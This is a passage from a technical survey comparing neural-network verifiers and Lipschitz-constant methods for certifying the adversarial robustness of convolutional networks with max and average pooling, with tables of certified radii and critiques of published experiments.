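Boopathy and colleagues compared two versions of LeNet on MNIST, one with max pooling and one without. The unpooled version applies the same convolutions to larger feature maps. The table gives average certified radii and attack bounds over ten random test images, along with the radii later obtained for the pooled network using MaxLin's planes.

| Norm | Pooled, CNN-Cert | Pooled, MaxLin | Unpooled, CNN-Cert | Pooled, attack bound | Unpooled, attack bound |
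|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ | 0.0120 | 0.0209 | 0.0273 | 0.1705 | 0.1240 |
| l2 | 0.0654 | 0.1175 | 0.2051 | 5.13 | 3.78 |
| l1 | 0.179 | 0.323 | 0.666 | 21.6 | 22.2 |

Under l∞, CNN-Cert certified more than twice the radius for the network without pooling, but the attack needed a 38% larger change to break the network with pooling. Under l2, the network with the larger certified radius was again the one that the attack broke with a smaller change. Under l1, the network without pooling had the larger certified radius, and the attack needed a 3% larger change to break it.

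These numbers don't show which network is more robust. The true average l∞ radius lies between 0.0209 and 0.1705 with pooling and between 0.0273 and 0.1240 without it, so the second range falls inside the first. Boopathy and colleagues also tested only one randomly chosen wrong class per image, and a smaller change might produce a different wrong class. They suggest using CNN-Cert to search for more robust architectures, but here that would mean choosing the network without pooling, which the l∞ attack broke more easily.

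A third measure, CLEVER, doesn't help much. It estimates the robust radius without proving it, and gave 0.0714 with pooling and 0.1261 without. The second estimate is higher than the attack bound of 0.1240, so it must be too high for at least one image.

### How much of the gap came from the verifier

MaxLin's radii are comparable with the older ones only if the network and images are the same. They appear to be the same for the ReLU LeNet. When Xiao and colleagues ran CNN-Cert's own pooling bound on it, they got radii of 0.01204, 0.06534 and 0.17937 in the three norms, all within 0.0001 of the 2018 values. The tanh LeNet was probably a different network, since its radius was 0.0170 in 2018 and 0.0061 in the new run.

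For the ReLU LeNet, changing only the pooling planes raised the certified l∞ radius by 74%. The change closed 58% of the gap to the unpooled network under l∞, 37% under l2 and 30% under l1, so at least those shares of the original gap came from loose pooling bounds.

The rest could come from the remaining slack or from a real difference in robustness. Even a real difference might not be due to pooling, because Boopathy and colleagues trained only one network of each design. They repeated the measurements on the pooled network with 100 images and got similar results (a certified l∞ radius of 0.0124 and an attack bound of 0.1737), but they list no such check for the unpooled network.

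### MaxLin with bound propagation

Xiao and colleagues tested MaxLin inside CNN-Cert on 15 networks, with ten images per network. They replaced only the verifier's pooling planes. The table gives some of the average certified l∞ radii.

| Network | CNN-Cert | Ti-Lin | MaxLin |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet with sigmoid | 0.0168 | 0.0204 | 0.0257 |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 0.0132 | 0.0184 | 0.0208 |
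| MNIST, 5 layers | 0.0129 | 0.0182 | 0.0271 |
| MNIST, 8 layers | 0.0085 | 0.0122 | 0.0167 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 layers | 0.00108 | 0.00129 | 0.00147 |
| CIFAR-10, 8 layers | 0.00056 | 0.00070 | 0.00085 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 7 layers | 0.00077 | 0.00123 | 0.00128 |

MaxLin had the largest certified radius on every network and in every norm, at almost the same running time. Its biggest gain over CNN-Cert was 111%, on the five-layer MNIST network.

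However, the radii for colour images are tiny. A radius of 0.00128 is about a third of one brightness step (1/255, or about 0.0039), so no other image stored with 256 brightness levels lies within it. Certification took about three hours per image on the Tiny ImageNet network, which has 703,512 hidden values.

MaxLin's lead was smaller against 3DCertify, which searches for a good upper plane. Xiao and colleagues compared the two methods in ERAN, a verifier that includes DeepPoly's bounds and can also relax several ReLUs together. On nine of 11 networks, MaxLin's radius was only 1% to 6% larger than 3DCertify's. It was 40% larger on one small MNIST network and 1% smaller on the sigmoid LeNet. MaxLin's main advantage was running up to five times as fast as 3DCertify.

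The same planes gave quite different radii in the two verifiers. For the pooled ReLU LeNet, MaxLin certified a radius of 0.0209 in CNN-Cert but only 0.0112 in ERAN. The two tests used different images, and the CNN-Cert test was easier because it ruled out only one random wrong class instead of all nine.

A good pooling plane can matter more than branch and bound. On a small CIFAR-10 network called Conv_MaxPool, MaxLin with ordinary bound propagation certified up to 9.1 percentage points more images than either α,β-CROWN or MN-BaB, which combines branch and bound with multi-neuron relaxations. It was up to 96 times as fast as α,β-CROWN. The reported gains are all multiples of 1/33, so they were probably measured on about 33 images.

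### Ti-Lin in three verifiers

In their Ti-Lin experiments, Xiao and colleagues fixed the perturbation size and counted how many images each verifier could certify. The l∞ limit was 2/255 for most MNIST networks and 0.001, about a quarter of a brightness step, for CIFAR-10. Their percentages cover only images that the network classified correctly before perturbation. The "limit from attacks" is the share of these images that PGD failed to get misclassified. PGD is an attack that repeatedly changes the image in the direction that most increases the network's error.

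| Network | Images | DeepPoly | DeepPoly with Ti-Lin | α,β-CROWN | α,β-CROWN with MaxLin | α,β-CROWN with Ti-Lin | Limit from attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Conv_MaxPool | 81 | 39.5 | 53.1 | 45.7 | 60.5 | 66.7 | 93.8 |
| MNIST, ConvNet_MaxPool | 96 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 10.4 | 19.8 | 71.9 |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 94 | 79.8 | 89.4 | 79.8 | 92.6 | 92.6 | 98.9 |
| MNIST, 5 layers | 99 | 90.9 | 92.9 | 9.1 | 68.7 | 85.9 | 100 |
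| MNIST, 6 layers | 99 | 78.8 | 85.9 | 4.0 | 71.7 | 73.7 | 99.0 |
| MNIST, 7 layers | 91 | 81.3 | 90.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| MNIST, 8 layers | 99 | 38.4 | 77.8 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 99.0 |
| CIFAR-10, Conv_MaxPool | 48 | 0 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 6.3 | 93.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers | 16 | 68.8 | 75.0 | 0 | 0 | 6.3 | 87.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers | 14 | 85.7 | 85.7 | 7.1 | 57.1 | 85.7 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers | 29 | 13.8 | 37.9 | 0 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 72.7 |
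| CIFAR-10, 8 layers | 12 | 41.7 | 50.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 91.7 |

The CIFAR-10 samples are very small. Xiao and colleagues say they used the correctly classified images among the first 100. For networks with about 70% accuracy, that should give about 70 images each, but the samples contain 12 to 29. The table leaves out the four-layer CIFAR-10 network because its published α,β-CROWN results seem to mix samples of 11 and 27 images.

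When used in DeepPoly, Ti-Lin's planes helped most on the eight-layer MNIST network, where they roughly doubled the number of certified images. 3DCertify had already achieved most of that gain, reaching 70.7%.

Multi-neuron relaxations of the ReLUs added little. With Ti-Lin's planes, ERAN certified the same share as DeepPoly on ten of the 13 networks. MN-BaB matched DeepPoly without Ti-Lin on 12 of 13. This is consistent with the pooling bounds being the bottleneck, though a time limit could also explain it. The nominal limit was 180 seconds, but ERAN averaged 17 minutes per image on one network, so the limit can't have covered the whole run.

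α,β-CROWN had up to 3,600 seconds for branch and bound, yet it did much worse than DeepPoly on most of the deeper networks. On the seven-layer MNIST network it certified none of the 91 images with any of the three pooling bounds, although the attack failed on all of them. It ran out of time on 98.9% of the images. DeepPoly with Ti-Lin's planes certified 90.1%.

Xiao and colleagues warn against comparing these two results because they converted the files of the four- to eight-layer networks for α,β-CROWN, and they say that conversion affects robustness. But if the converted network computes the same function, it is equally robust and DeepPoly's proofs also apply to it, so the 0% is purely a failure of the verifier. On the three networks that needed no conversion, branch and bound helped. With Ti-Lin's planes, it raised the certified share on the MNIST Conv_MaxPool network from 53.1% to 66.7%,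 but the average time rose from 1.4 seconds to 1.4 minutes.

Xiao and colleagues report their largest gain, 78.6 percentage points, on the six-layer CIFAR-10 network, which they tested on 14 images. α,β-CROWN certified one of them with its own pooling bounds, eight with MaxLin's and 12 with Ti-Lin's, so the gain is 11 images. DeepPoly also certified 12 of the 14 with its own simple bound, in about a minute per image instead of six.

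### Why MaxLin and Ti-Lin each come out ahead

The two sets of experiments come from largely the same research group, and their results are consistent. As the earlier analysis of the planes suggests, MaxLin did better in CNN-Cert, where the ReLUs stay relaxed, and Ti-Lin did at least as well in α,β-CROWN, where splitting makes the ReLUs exact. Ti-Lin's clearest advantage was on the five-layer MNIST network, where it certified 17 more of the 99 images than MaxLin.

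The later experiments compare the two methods only in α,β-CROWN. They also include Ti-Lin's results in CNN-Cert, but not MaxLin's larger radii for the same networks. Users therefore have more reason to choose MaxLin for a quick certificate from bound propagation, and Ti-Lin when they can run branch and bound.

Hybrid-Lin switches between the two planes depending on whether the ReLUs in a window are exact, and its results support this explanation only weakly. It improved MaxLin's margin bounds by less than one unit, while MaxLin's and Ti-Lin's bounds sometimes differed by several units. Xiao and colleagues tested it with bound propagation before any splitting, when few ReLUs have become exact. They don't report its certified accuracy after branch and bound, where combining the planes should matter most.

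### PointNets and large pooling windows

A PointNet classifies an object from a set of 3D points. It applies the same small network to each point and then takes the maximum of each feature over all the points, so with 64 points, each pooling window has 64 values.

In the MaxLin experiments, Xiao and colleagues took 100 randomly chosen objects from ModelNet40, a collection of shapes in 40 categories, and allowed each coordinate to move by up to 0.005. The table gives the certified percentages.

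| Points | DeepPoly | 3DCertify | Ti-Lin | MaxLin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 72.7 | 74.0 | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| 32 | 54.9 | 58.5 | 58.5 | 64.6 |
| 64 | 32.6 | 40.7 | 36.0 | 47.7 |
| 128 | 4.5 | 11.4 | 2.3 | 14.8 |
| 256 | 1.1 | 4.5 | 1.1 | 4.5 |

All four methods certify far fewer objects as the number of points grows. Larger pooling windows can make the relaxation less accurate, but PointNets with more points could also be less robust. There are no attack bounds to separate the two explanations, because PGD in its usual form doesn't apply to these networks.

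Whether Ti-Lin or 3DCertify certifies more objects depends on the sample. With 64 points, 3DCertify certified 35 of 86 correctly classified objects here, and Ti-Lin certified 31. In the Ti-Lin experiments, which used other samples, 3DCertify certified 18 of 64 and Ti-Lin certified 19. In those experiments, Ti-Lin certified one more object than 3DCertify on four of the five PointNets, and they tied on the fifth.

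The fifth was a 64-point network trained with interval bounds. DeepPoly certified 88.3% of objects on this network for changes of up to 0.01, compared with 12.1% on a 64-point network trained on adversarial examples. This difference was much larger than any produced by the choice of pooling plane.

### Branch and bound needs to split the pooling layer too

Splitting ReLUs can't always remove the error from max pooling. Suppose two inputs to a pooling window come from ReLUs that are always on, and both range from 1 to 2. There is no ReLU left to split, but either input could be the larger one, so a single upper plane still leaves a gap above the true maximum. For networks with max pooling, branch and bound is complete only if it also splits the pooling windows, splits the input region, or rewrites the pooling layer with ReLUs.

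Xiao and colleagues measured the effect of rewriting in two verifiers. The table gives certified percentages on two MNIST networks.

| Network and radius | α,β-CROWN, rewritten | α,β-CROWN with Ti-Lin | ERAN, rewritten | ERAN with Ti-Lin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv_MaxPool, 0.008 | 56.8 | 65.4 | 7.4 | 45.7 |
| ConvNet_MaxPool, 0.020 | 60 | 80 | 0 | 65 |
| ConvNet_MaxPool, 0.040 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 35 |

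Rewriting worsened the results much less in α,β-CROWN on the first two rows, probably because α,β-CROWN can split the new ReLUs. Rewriting was still slow, averaging 295 seconds per image on ConvNet_MaxPool at radius 0.020, compared with 0.7 seconds with Ti-Lin.

Rewriting can nevertheless certify more images than a verifier's own pooling bound. On the MNIST Conv_MaxPool network, α,β-CROWN's default bound certified 37 of 81 images at a radius of 2/255 (about 0.0078), while the rewritten network gave 46 of 81 at the slightly larger radius of 0.008. The time limits may have differed, but the result suggests that rewriting can be worthwhile despite its loose bounds if the verifier can then split them. Rewriting showed no such advantage on the other network.

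### Max pooling in the verification competition

By 2025, the α,β-CROWN team had won VNN-COMP five years in a row. *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification* (Wyllie, 2024) reports the fourth win.

These wins are weak evidence about max pooling. The clearest test of it among the benchmarks is VGG16, which has five max-pooling layers. A benchmark entered the regular track if at least half of the participants voted for it (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). VGG16 got fewer votes than that and was in the extended track. α,β-CROWN, PyRAT, NNV and nnenum entered it, but NeuralSAT, which came second overall, entered only the regular benchmarks.

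The scoring also rewards caution. In 2025 a tool gained 10 points for a correct answer, lost 150 for a wrong one and received none for a timeout. A tool with loose pooling bounds could therefore leave a hard case unsolved without losing points.

α,β-CROWN uses bound propagation with branch and bound, and can also use mixed-integer programming on smaller networks. NNV first searches for a counterexample and then tries increasingly precise descriptions of the set of possible outputs, ending with an exact analysis where possible. It also has a statistical method for larger networks, but this gives probabilistic guarantees rather than certificates.

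### Newer branch-and-bound methods

Recent methods are designed to get more information from each split. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) presents BICCOS, which α,β-CROWN now uses. Suppose the verifier has proved that no counterexample exists when two particular ReLUs are both on. Let z₁ and z₂ equal 1 when those ReLUs are on and 0 when they are off. The verifier can then add the constraint z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1 to other subproblems, which tightens their bounds and avoids checking the same combination again.

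*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al., 2025) uses each split to tighten the ranges at the hidden layers. Verifiers usually compute these ranges once, before any splitting, because repeating the full calculation for every subproblem takes too long. In one example, the full calculation would take 10 seconds per subproblem, compared with 0.3 seconds for the new method.

The method has a fast version and a more precise one. Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between −1 and 1, and a split adds the constraint x₁ + x₂ ≤ −1. The verifier must compute a lower bound on −2x₁ − x₂.

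- Without the constraint, the lower bound is −3.
- The fast version shrinks the box around the inputs. Since x₂ is at least −1, x₁ can be at most 0, and the same holds for x₂. The lower bound over the smaller box is 0.
- The precise version applies the constraint itself and gets the exact minimum, 1, at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = −1.

Zhou and colleagues reduced the number of subproblems by up to 96% on some benchmarks. Their method can narrow ranges at any layer, so it could also help with max pooling, where narrower input ranges give a tighter upper plane and can determine which input is the largest.

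Other work focuses on choosing what to split. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) and *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) both split one ReLU at a time. Shmuel and Katz describe the usual rule more generally as creating one case for each linear piece of a function, which would mean up to four cases for a 2 × 2 max pooling window.

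## Lipschitz constants of convolution and pooling

Bound propagation computes new linear bounds for every image. A Lipschitz method can instead use one number per layer, which the verifier computes once and reuses for all images. For a pooling layer, this number limits how much the layer can amplify a change in its input, so the verifier doesn't need bounding planes.

### From a constant to a radius

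As explained earlier, if the margin is δ and the network's l2 Lipschitz constant is at most L, no perturbation smaller than δ/(√2·L) can change the answer. The √2 comes from the smallest l2 change in the scores that lets a rival catch up with the highest one. This change lowers the top score by δ/2 and raises the runner-up by δ/2, which moves the list of scores by

√(δ²/4 + δ²/4) = δ/√2.

A perturbation of size ε moves the list of class scores by at most Lε, which is too little to change the predicted class if ε is below the certified radius. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (Avant and Morgansen, 2021) proves this for any number of classes. The radius depends on how much the gap between two scores can change, which is at most √2Lε under the l2 norm. Under l∞, both scores can move by Lε in opposite directions, so the factor √2 becomes 2. Under l1, the two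 movements add up to at most Lε, so the factor is 1.

The factor √2 often makes the bound looser than necessary, and a verifier can avoid it by bounding the difference between two scores directly. Suppose the last layer computes two scores with the weights (3, 4) and (3, 3). The layer's l2 constant is 6.54, so the general rule bounds the change in the margin by √2 × 6.54 ≈ 9.25 times the change in the layer's inputs. But the difference between the scores has the weights (0, 1), so the margin can change by no more than the inputs do.

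The product rule gives a value for L. If a layer g has the constant L₁ and the next layer h has the constant L₂, then

‖h(g(x)) − h(g(x₀))‖ ≤ L₂‖g(x) − g(x₀)‖ ≤ L₂L₁‖x − x₀‖.

Repeating the step bounds the whole network by the product of its layers' constants.

The Lipschitz constant of an activation function is its steepest slope, which is 1 for ReLU, tanh and arctan, ¼ for the sigmoid and about 1.13 for GELU. The sigmoid's small constant doesn't make a network more robust, because replacing a tanh with an equivalent sigmoid doubles the weights before and after it, which cancels the ¼.

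### The norm of a convolution

The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer Wx + b is the norm of W. Under l∞ this is the largest row sum of absolute weights, and under l1 it is the largest column sum. Both can be computed directly from the filter's weights, and both are 3 for the filter (2, −1) on four inputs. Under l2 the constant is the spectral norm, the square root of the largest eigenvalue of WᵀW, which is harder to compute.

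The standard method is power iteration, according to the survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026). It starts with any input, multiplies it by W and then by Wᵀ, and repeats. The input gradually turns towards the direction that W stretches most. Multiplying by W is just running the convolution without its constant term, and multiplying by Wᵀ is running the transposed convolution, so the program never builds the matrix. For the filter (2, −1) and the starting input (1, −1, 1, −1), the steps are:

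| Input | After the convolution | Stretch |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | (3, −3, 3) | 2.598 |
| (6, −9, 9, −3) | (21, −27, 21) | 2.790 |
| (42, −75, 69, −21) | (159, −219, 159) | 2.797 |

The true norm is 2.798. Every value in the last column is a factor by which some actual input is stretched, so power iteration approaches the norm from below. If it stops early, the estimate is slightly too small and the radius slightly too large, so a strict proof must allow for the remaining error.

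Another method uses the Fourier transform and assumes circular padding, where the filter wraps around from one edge of the image to the other. The transform splits the convolution into independent parts, one for each frequency. With one channel, each part multiplies by a single number, and the spectral norm is the largest absolute value of these numbers. For the filter (2, −1) on four inputs, the absolute values are 1, 2.24, 3 and 2.24, so the norm is 3. The layer without padding uses three of the four rows of the circular matrix, so its norm is at most 3. With several channels, each frequency has a small matrix instead of a number.

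This split does not hold for other kinds of padding or larger strides. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) therefore checks its layers with a precise method that works for any padding or stride, and uses that method to confirm the results of a faster one.

### The constants of pooling layers

For max pooling, start with a single window. Let x and y be two sets of values for it, and suppose x has the larger maximum, at position k. Since the maximum of y is at least yₖ,

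max x − max y ≤ xₖ − yₖ.

The output therefore never changes by more than the largest change in the window, so the constant under l∞ is 1, whether or not the windows overlap. Under an lp norm, the pth power of the output's change is at most the sum of the pth powers of the changes in the window. Summing over all windows counts each input once for every window that contains it. If no input belongs to more than m windows, the total is at most m times the pth power of the norm of the input's change, so the constant is at most m^(1/p). The constant equals this bound when some input is the largest in all m of its windows, because raising that input raises m outputs equally.

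Windows that don't overlap have m = 1, so their constant is 1 in every norm. For k × k windows with stride s on a large enough map, Avant and Morgansen give m = ⌈k/s⌉², where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 3 × 3 windows and stride 2, m is 4 and the l2 constant is 2. They remark that other authors sometimes overlook the overlap. Treating three of these 3 × 3, stride-2 layers as having constant 1 would make the claimed radius eight times too large.

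Average pooling over non-overlapping windows of n values has an l2 Lipschitz constant of 1/√n. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of n changes is at most √n times their l2 norm, so their mean is at most 1/√n times that norm, with equality when all the values in a window change equally. Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2022) prove the same result slightly differently in *Lipschitz constant estimation for 1D convolutional neural networks*. The l1 constant is 1/n, and the l∞ constant is 1 because a mean can change as much as its inputs do.

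| Pooling layer | l1 | l2 | l∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max, 2 × 2, stride 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Max, 3 × 3, stride 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Max, 3 × 3, stride 1 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Average, 2 × 2, stride 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Average, 3 × 3, stride 2 | 4/9 | at most 2/3 | 1 |
| Global average, 8 × 8 map | 1/64 | 1/8 | 1 |

The case in the third row occurs in a real object detector. *LipSSD* (2026) replaces most of the detector's max pooling with l2-norm pooling, which outputs the square root of the sum of squares in each window. L2-norm pooling preserves the size of gradients only if its windows don't overlap, so the paper keeps the one overlapping max-pooling layer, which multiplies the detector's bound by 3.

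### Does average pooling make a network safer?

For 2 × 2 windows, average pooling has half the l2 Lipschitz constant of max pooling. Halving the constant would double the certified radius if the margin stayed the same, but the choice of pooling also affects the margin.

The table gives l2 radii for an example with one pooling window of four values, where the margin equals the pooled value. The values can be negative because the activation comes after the pooling layer. The certificate for average pooling is exact here, so it needs only one column.

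| Values in the window | Max pooling, certified | Max pooling, true | Average pooling, certified and true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0, 0, 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 0.9, 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.01 | 0.80 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the first row, averaging halves the constant but divides the margin by four. Max pooling has the larger certified radius whenever the largest value is more than half the total. In the last row, average pooling has twice the certified radius, but the two true radii are equal. An attacker has to lower all four values to reduce the maximum to zero, and the constant 1 doesn't reflect this.

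The result reverses if a high pooled value counts against the correct class. If the margin is 1 minus the pooled value, raising a single value in the second row's window by 0.1 removes the margin under max pooling. Under average pooling, the smallest l2 change that removes it raises all four values by 0.6, a distance of 1.2.

Training can also undo the advantage of a small constant, since doubling the weights after a 2 × 2 average restores an l2 constant of 1. Under l∞, both kinds of pooling have constant 1, so neither has an advantage. It is therefore impossible to tell from the pooling constant alone which design is more robust, or even which has the larger certified radius.

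### How loose the product is

On the four-layer MNIST network without pooling, CNN-Cert certified an l∞ radius of 0.0491, about 245 times the 0.0002 obtained from the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. Overestimating each of the four constants by a factor of 4 would be enough to produce a gap of this size.

One reason the product of the layers' constants can exceed the network's constant is that successive layers stretch different directions. Suppose the first layer multiplies its two inputs by 2 and ½, and the second multiplies them by ½ and 2, with a ReLU in between. Each layer has constant 2, so the product is 4, but the two layers together stretch no input by more than 2 × ½ = 1.

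Another cause is that the product covers every possible input, including images nothing like the one being tested. A ReLU that stays off throughout the allowed region passes on no change, but the product still counts its weights in full.

### Constants for one neighbourhood

Avant and Morgansen address the second cause with local Lipschitz constants, which limit how far the output can move from its value at one image. If a ReLU's input is y₀ at the original image and at most ȳ in the allowed region, its local constant is

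(ReLU(ȳ) − ReLU(y₀)) / (ȳ − y₀).

This is 0 if the ReLU stays off, 1 if it starts on, and between 0 and 1 if it starts off but can switch on.

In the earlier example, the filter (2, −1) turns the inputs 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0 into 0.8, 0.1 and −0.4. Under an l2 perturbation of 0.1, each output can rise by at most 0.22, so the third ReLU stays off. The verifier can therefore delete its row, which reduces the norm of the layer from 2.80 to 2.65. Under a perturbation of 0.2, the third ReLU can barely switch on, and the verifier multiplies its row by 0.11 instead.

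The method goes through the network layer by layer, multiplying the permitted change by each layer's constant to get the permitted change for the next layer. Max pooling keeps its global constant √m. Since the local constants grow with the perturbation, the verifier has to search for the largest radius that still passes the margin test.

Avant and Morgansen tested this on one image per network. On an MNIST network with two 2 × 2 max-pooling layers, the certified l2 radius rose from 0.00051 with global constants to 0.052 with local ones. On a CIFAR-10 network, it rose from 0.00039 to 0.0042. The MNIST radius with local constants is similar in size to CNN-Cert's average of 0.065 on the pooled LeNet, although the networks and images differ. One pass took 0.1 seconds on the MNIST network and 52 minutes on VGG16, mostly because finding the limits ȳ requires every row of each convolution's matrix.

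### Expanding the product

A different approach keeps the global constant but looks for cancellation between layers. Let W₀ and W₁ be the weights of two layers, and let D be a diagonal matrix with the slopes of the activations between them. Each slope lies between 0 and 1, so D = ½(I + Z), where the entries of Z lie between −1 and 1. The stretch of the two layers together is then at most

½‖W₁W₀‖ + ½‖W₁‖·‖W₀‖.

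The first term multiplies the matrices before taking the norm, so their weights can cancel. In the example with the factors 2 and ½, the bound is ½ × 1 + ½ × 4 = 2.5, compared with 4 for the product of the norms.

In *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, Pintore and Després (2024) improve the second term for the l1 and l∞ norms by replacing every weight with its absolute value and multiplying the matrices before taking the norm. In the example, this gives ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1, which is exact. However, the number of terms doubles with every activation layer.

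They extend the method to max pooling through the identity

max(x₁, x₂) = ½(x₁ + x₂) + ½|x₁ − x₂|.

The absolute value equals x₁ − x₂ or its negative, so the identity again has a fixed part and a part with an unknown sign. The "explicit" treatment applies the identity to pairs within the rows of a window and then to pairs within its columns. The "implicit" treatment covers the whole window in one step, writing the maximum as half the sum of all the values plus half the difference between the largest value and the sum of the others.

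Both treatments add the sizes of the two halves, which can overestimate the constant. For a non-overlapping 2 × 2 window, they still give the correct constant of 1 under l1, but under l∞ they give 2 instead of 1 for each pair, and so 4 for the window. Pintore and Després recommend the l1 norm partly for this reason.

Among several networks trained on MNIST, models A and B differ only in the first pooling layer, which is average pooling in A and max pooling in B. The second pooling layer is max pooling in both. The table gives bounds on the Lipschitz constants of the networks trained without regularisation.

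| Network and norm | Product, implicit | Best bound, implicit | Best bound, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, l1 | 2,172 | 235 | 31,190 |
| B, l1 | 8,916 | 995 | 636,400 |
| A, l∞ | 76,020 | 8,197 | 923,600 |
| B, l∞ | 392,500 | 33,280 | 17,520,000 |

The explicit bounds are far worse. The cause seems to be how the program built its pooling matrices, and probably not the identity itself. For a 2 × 2 window, the explicit and implicit treatments have the same norm, so their plain products should agree. In the published results for model B, the explicit product is 40,000 times the implicit one under l1 and 2,500 times under l∞, and retraining the network with regularisation doesn't change these ratios. Both ratios grow 16-fold in a model with twice as many filters, even though max pooling operates on each filter's map separately.

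The factor of 4 for each max-pooling layer also inflates the l∞ results. If model B's windows are 2 × 2, using the correct constant of 1 for both layers would reduce its plain product from 392,500 to about 24,500, which is lower than the best bound in the table.

Model B's best bound is about four times model A's in both norms. Under l1, this ratio matches the true constants of max and average pooling, which are 1 and ¼. Under l∞, the true constants are equal, and the overestimate for max pooling is enough to explain the gap. Pintore and Després give no margins, so the l1 gap doesn't show that model A has larger certified radii.

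### Semidefinite estimates

Semidefinite methods usually give tighter l2 bounds than the product rule, which measures changes at every hidden layer with the plain l2 norm. They get these bounds by measuring distance differently at each layer, and can give some directions more weight than others as long as no layer increases the weighted size of a change.

In the two-layer example, the method measures a change (d₁, d₂) after the first layer by ¼d₁² + 4d₂². The first layer multiplies by 2 and ½, so for an input change (e₁, e₂) this quantity is ¼(2e₁)² + 4(½e₂)² = e₁² + e₂², the squared l2 change in the input. The ReLUs can't increase it, because they never increase d₁ or d₂ in absolute value. The second layer multiplies by ½ and 2, so the squared l2 change in the output equals the quantity after the ReLUs. The output therefore never changes by more than the input, and the method proves a constant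 of 1.

In general, the weighted size at each layer is dᵀXd for some matrix X, and a solver searches for the matrices that give the smallest overall constant. This search is a semidefinite program. LipSDP (2019) solves such a program for fully connected networks. It can handle a convolution only if the convolution is written out as a full matrix, which soon becomes too large.

Pauli and colleagues avoid the full matrix for one-dimensional signals such as audio. They model a convolution as a system that processes the signal step by step and stores only the past inputs the filter needs. Their proof bounds the weighted change in the layer's output in terms of its inputs and stored values. Control engineers call such a bound dissipativity. The size of the optimization program depends on the filter and the number of channels but not on the length of the signal, so one solution covers signals of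 every length.

In their analysis, X can be any suitable matrix across the channels for average pooling but must be diagonal for max pooling, a difference that the layer constants don't show. Suppose two channels always change by the same amount at the same position, and a measure counts only the difference between the channels. The measured change is zero, and it stays zero after average pooling. Under max pooling, however, the first channel may take its value from one position and the second from another. If the changes at those positions differ, the measured change is no longer zero. Requiring X to be diagonal gives the solver fewer choices, which can loosen the bound even though max pooling's own constant is exact.

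*Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* (Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer, 2024) extends the researchers' earlier method to images, strided convolutions, residual layers and overlapping pooling. It also replaces one large condition for the whole network with a small one per layer, and proves that this split doesn't loosen the bound for fully connected networks.

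For a LeNet with max pooling on CIFAR-10, the semidefinite bound on the Lipschitz constant was 82.2 and took 108 seconds to compute. The product of the layers' constants was 109.5, so using the semidefinite bound instead enlarges every radius certified from the global constant by a third. For an LeNet with average pooling on MNIST, the semidefinite bound was 12.3 and the product was about 16. The largest ratio of output change to input change that a search found for this network was 3.6. The exact constant is at least that large, so using it in place of the semidefinite bound could enlarge the certified radii by at most a factor of 3.4.

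Semidefinite methods improve the bound more on deeper networks, but they also need more time and memory. For a CIFAR-10 network with six convolutions and no pooling, the full method ran out of memory on a laptop with 32 gigabytes. Pauli and colleagues then split the network into parts and multiplied the parts' bounds, which took seven and a half hours and gave a bound of 1,273, compared with 2,057 for the plain product. LipLT, which doesn't solve a semidefinite program, was faster and gave a tighter bound of 787. The search found a stretch of only 31, so the true constant could be anywhere between 31 and 787.

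Newer work tries to make such estimates faster or exact. Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, develop semidefinite bounds for larger networks, but they state the problem for fully connected layers with activation slopes between 0 and 1. A convolution fits this form only when written as a full matrix, and max pooling doesn't fit it directly. *ExLipBaB* (2026) computes exact constants for piecewise linear networks by branch and bound. It leaves convolutional networks to future work. According to the paper, the method would probably handle only the smallest of them unless it used their structure.

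## Networks trained or built to be certified

Verifiers and Lipschitz estimates analyze a trained network without changing it, and they rarely certify more than a tiny radius for networks trained in the ordinary way. Often the true radius is tiny too. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) tracks the margin of an ordinary 56-layer residual network as the input moves away from a CIFAR-10 photograph. The margin falls from 10.2 to zero after an l2 change of about 0.07, so no verifier could certify a larger radius for that photograph.

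Adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered by an attack, tends to produce networks that resist attacks but are hard to prove robust. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, trained one on CIFAR-10 to resist l∞ changes of up to 2/255. It classified 73.26% of the test images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, but branch and bound, with up to 600 seconds per image, certified only 1.2% of the first 500 test images.

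The two ways to make a network easier to certify are to train it on a verifier's bounds and to build it from layers whose Lipschitz constant is 1.

### Training on interval bounds

Training lowers a loss, a number that is large when the scores favour a wrong class. For robustness, training should lower the highest loss that any allowed perturbation can cause, but computing this worst-case loss is as hard as exact verification. An attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and a verifier gives an upper bound. Certified training uses the upper bound, which most methods compute with interval bound propagation (IBP) because it is fast enough to repeat at every training step.

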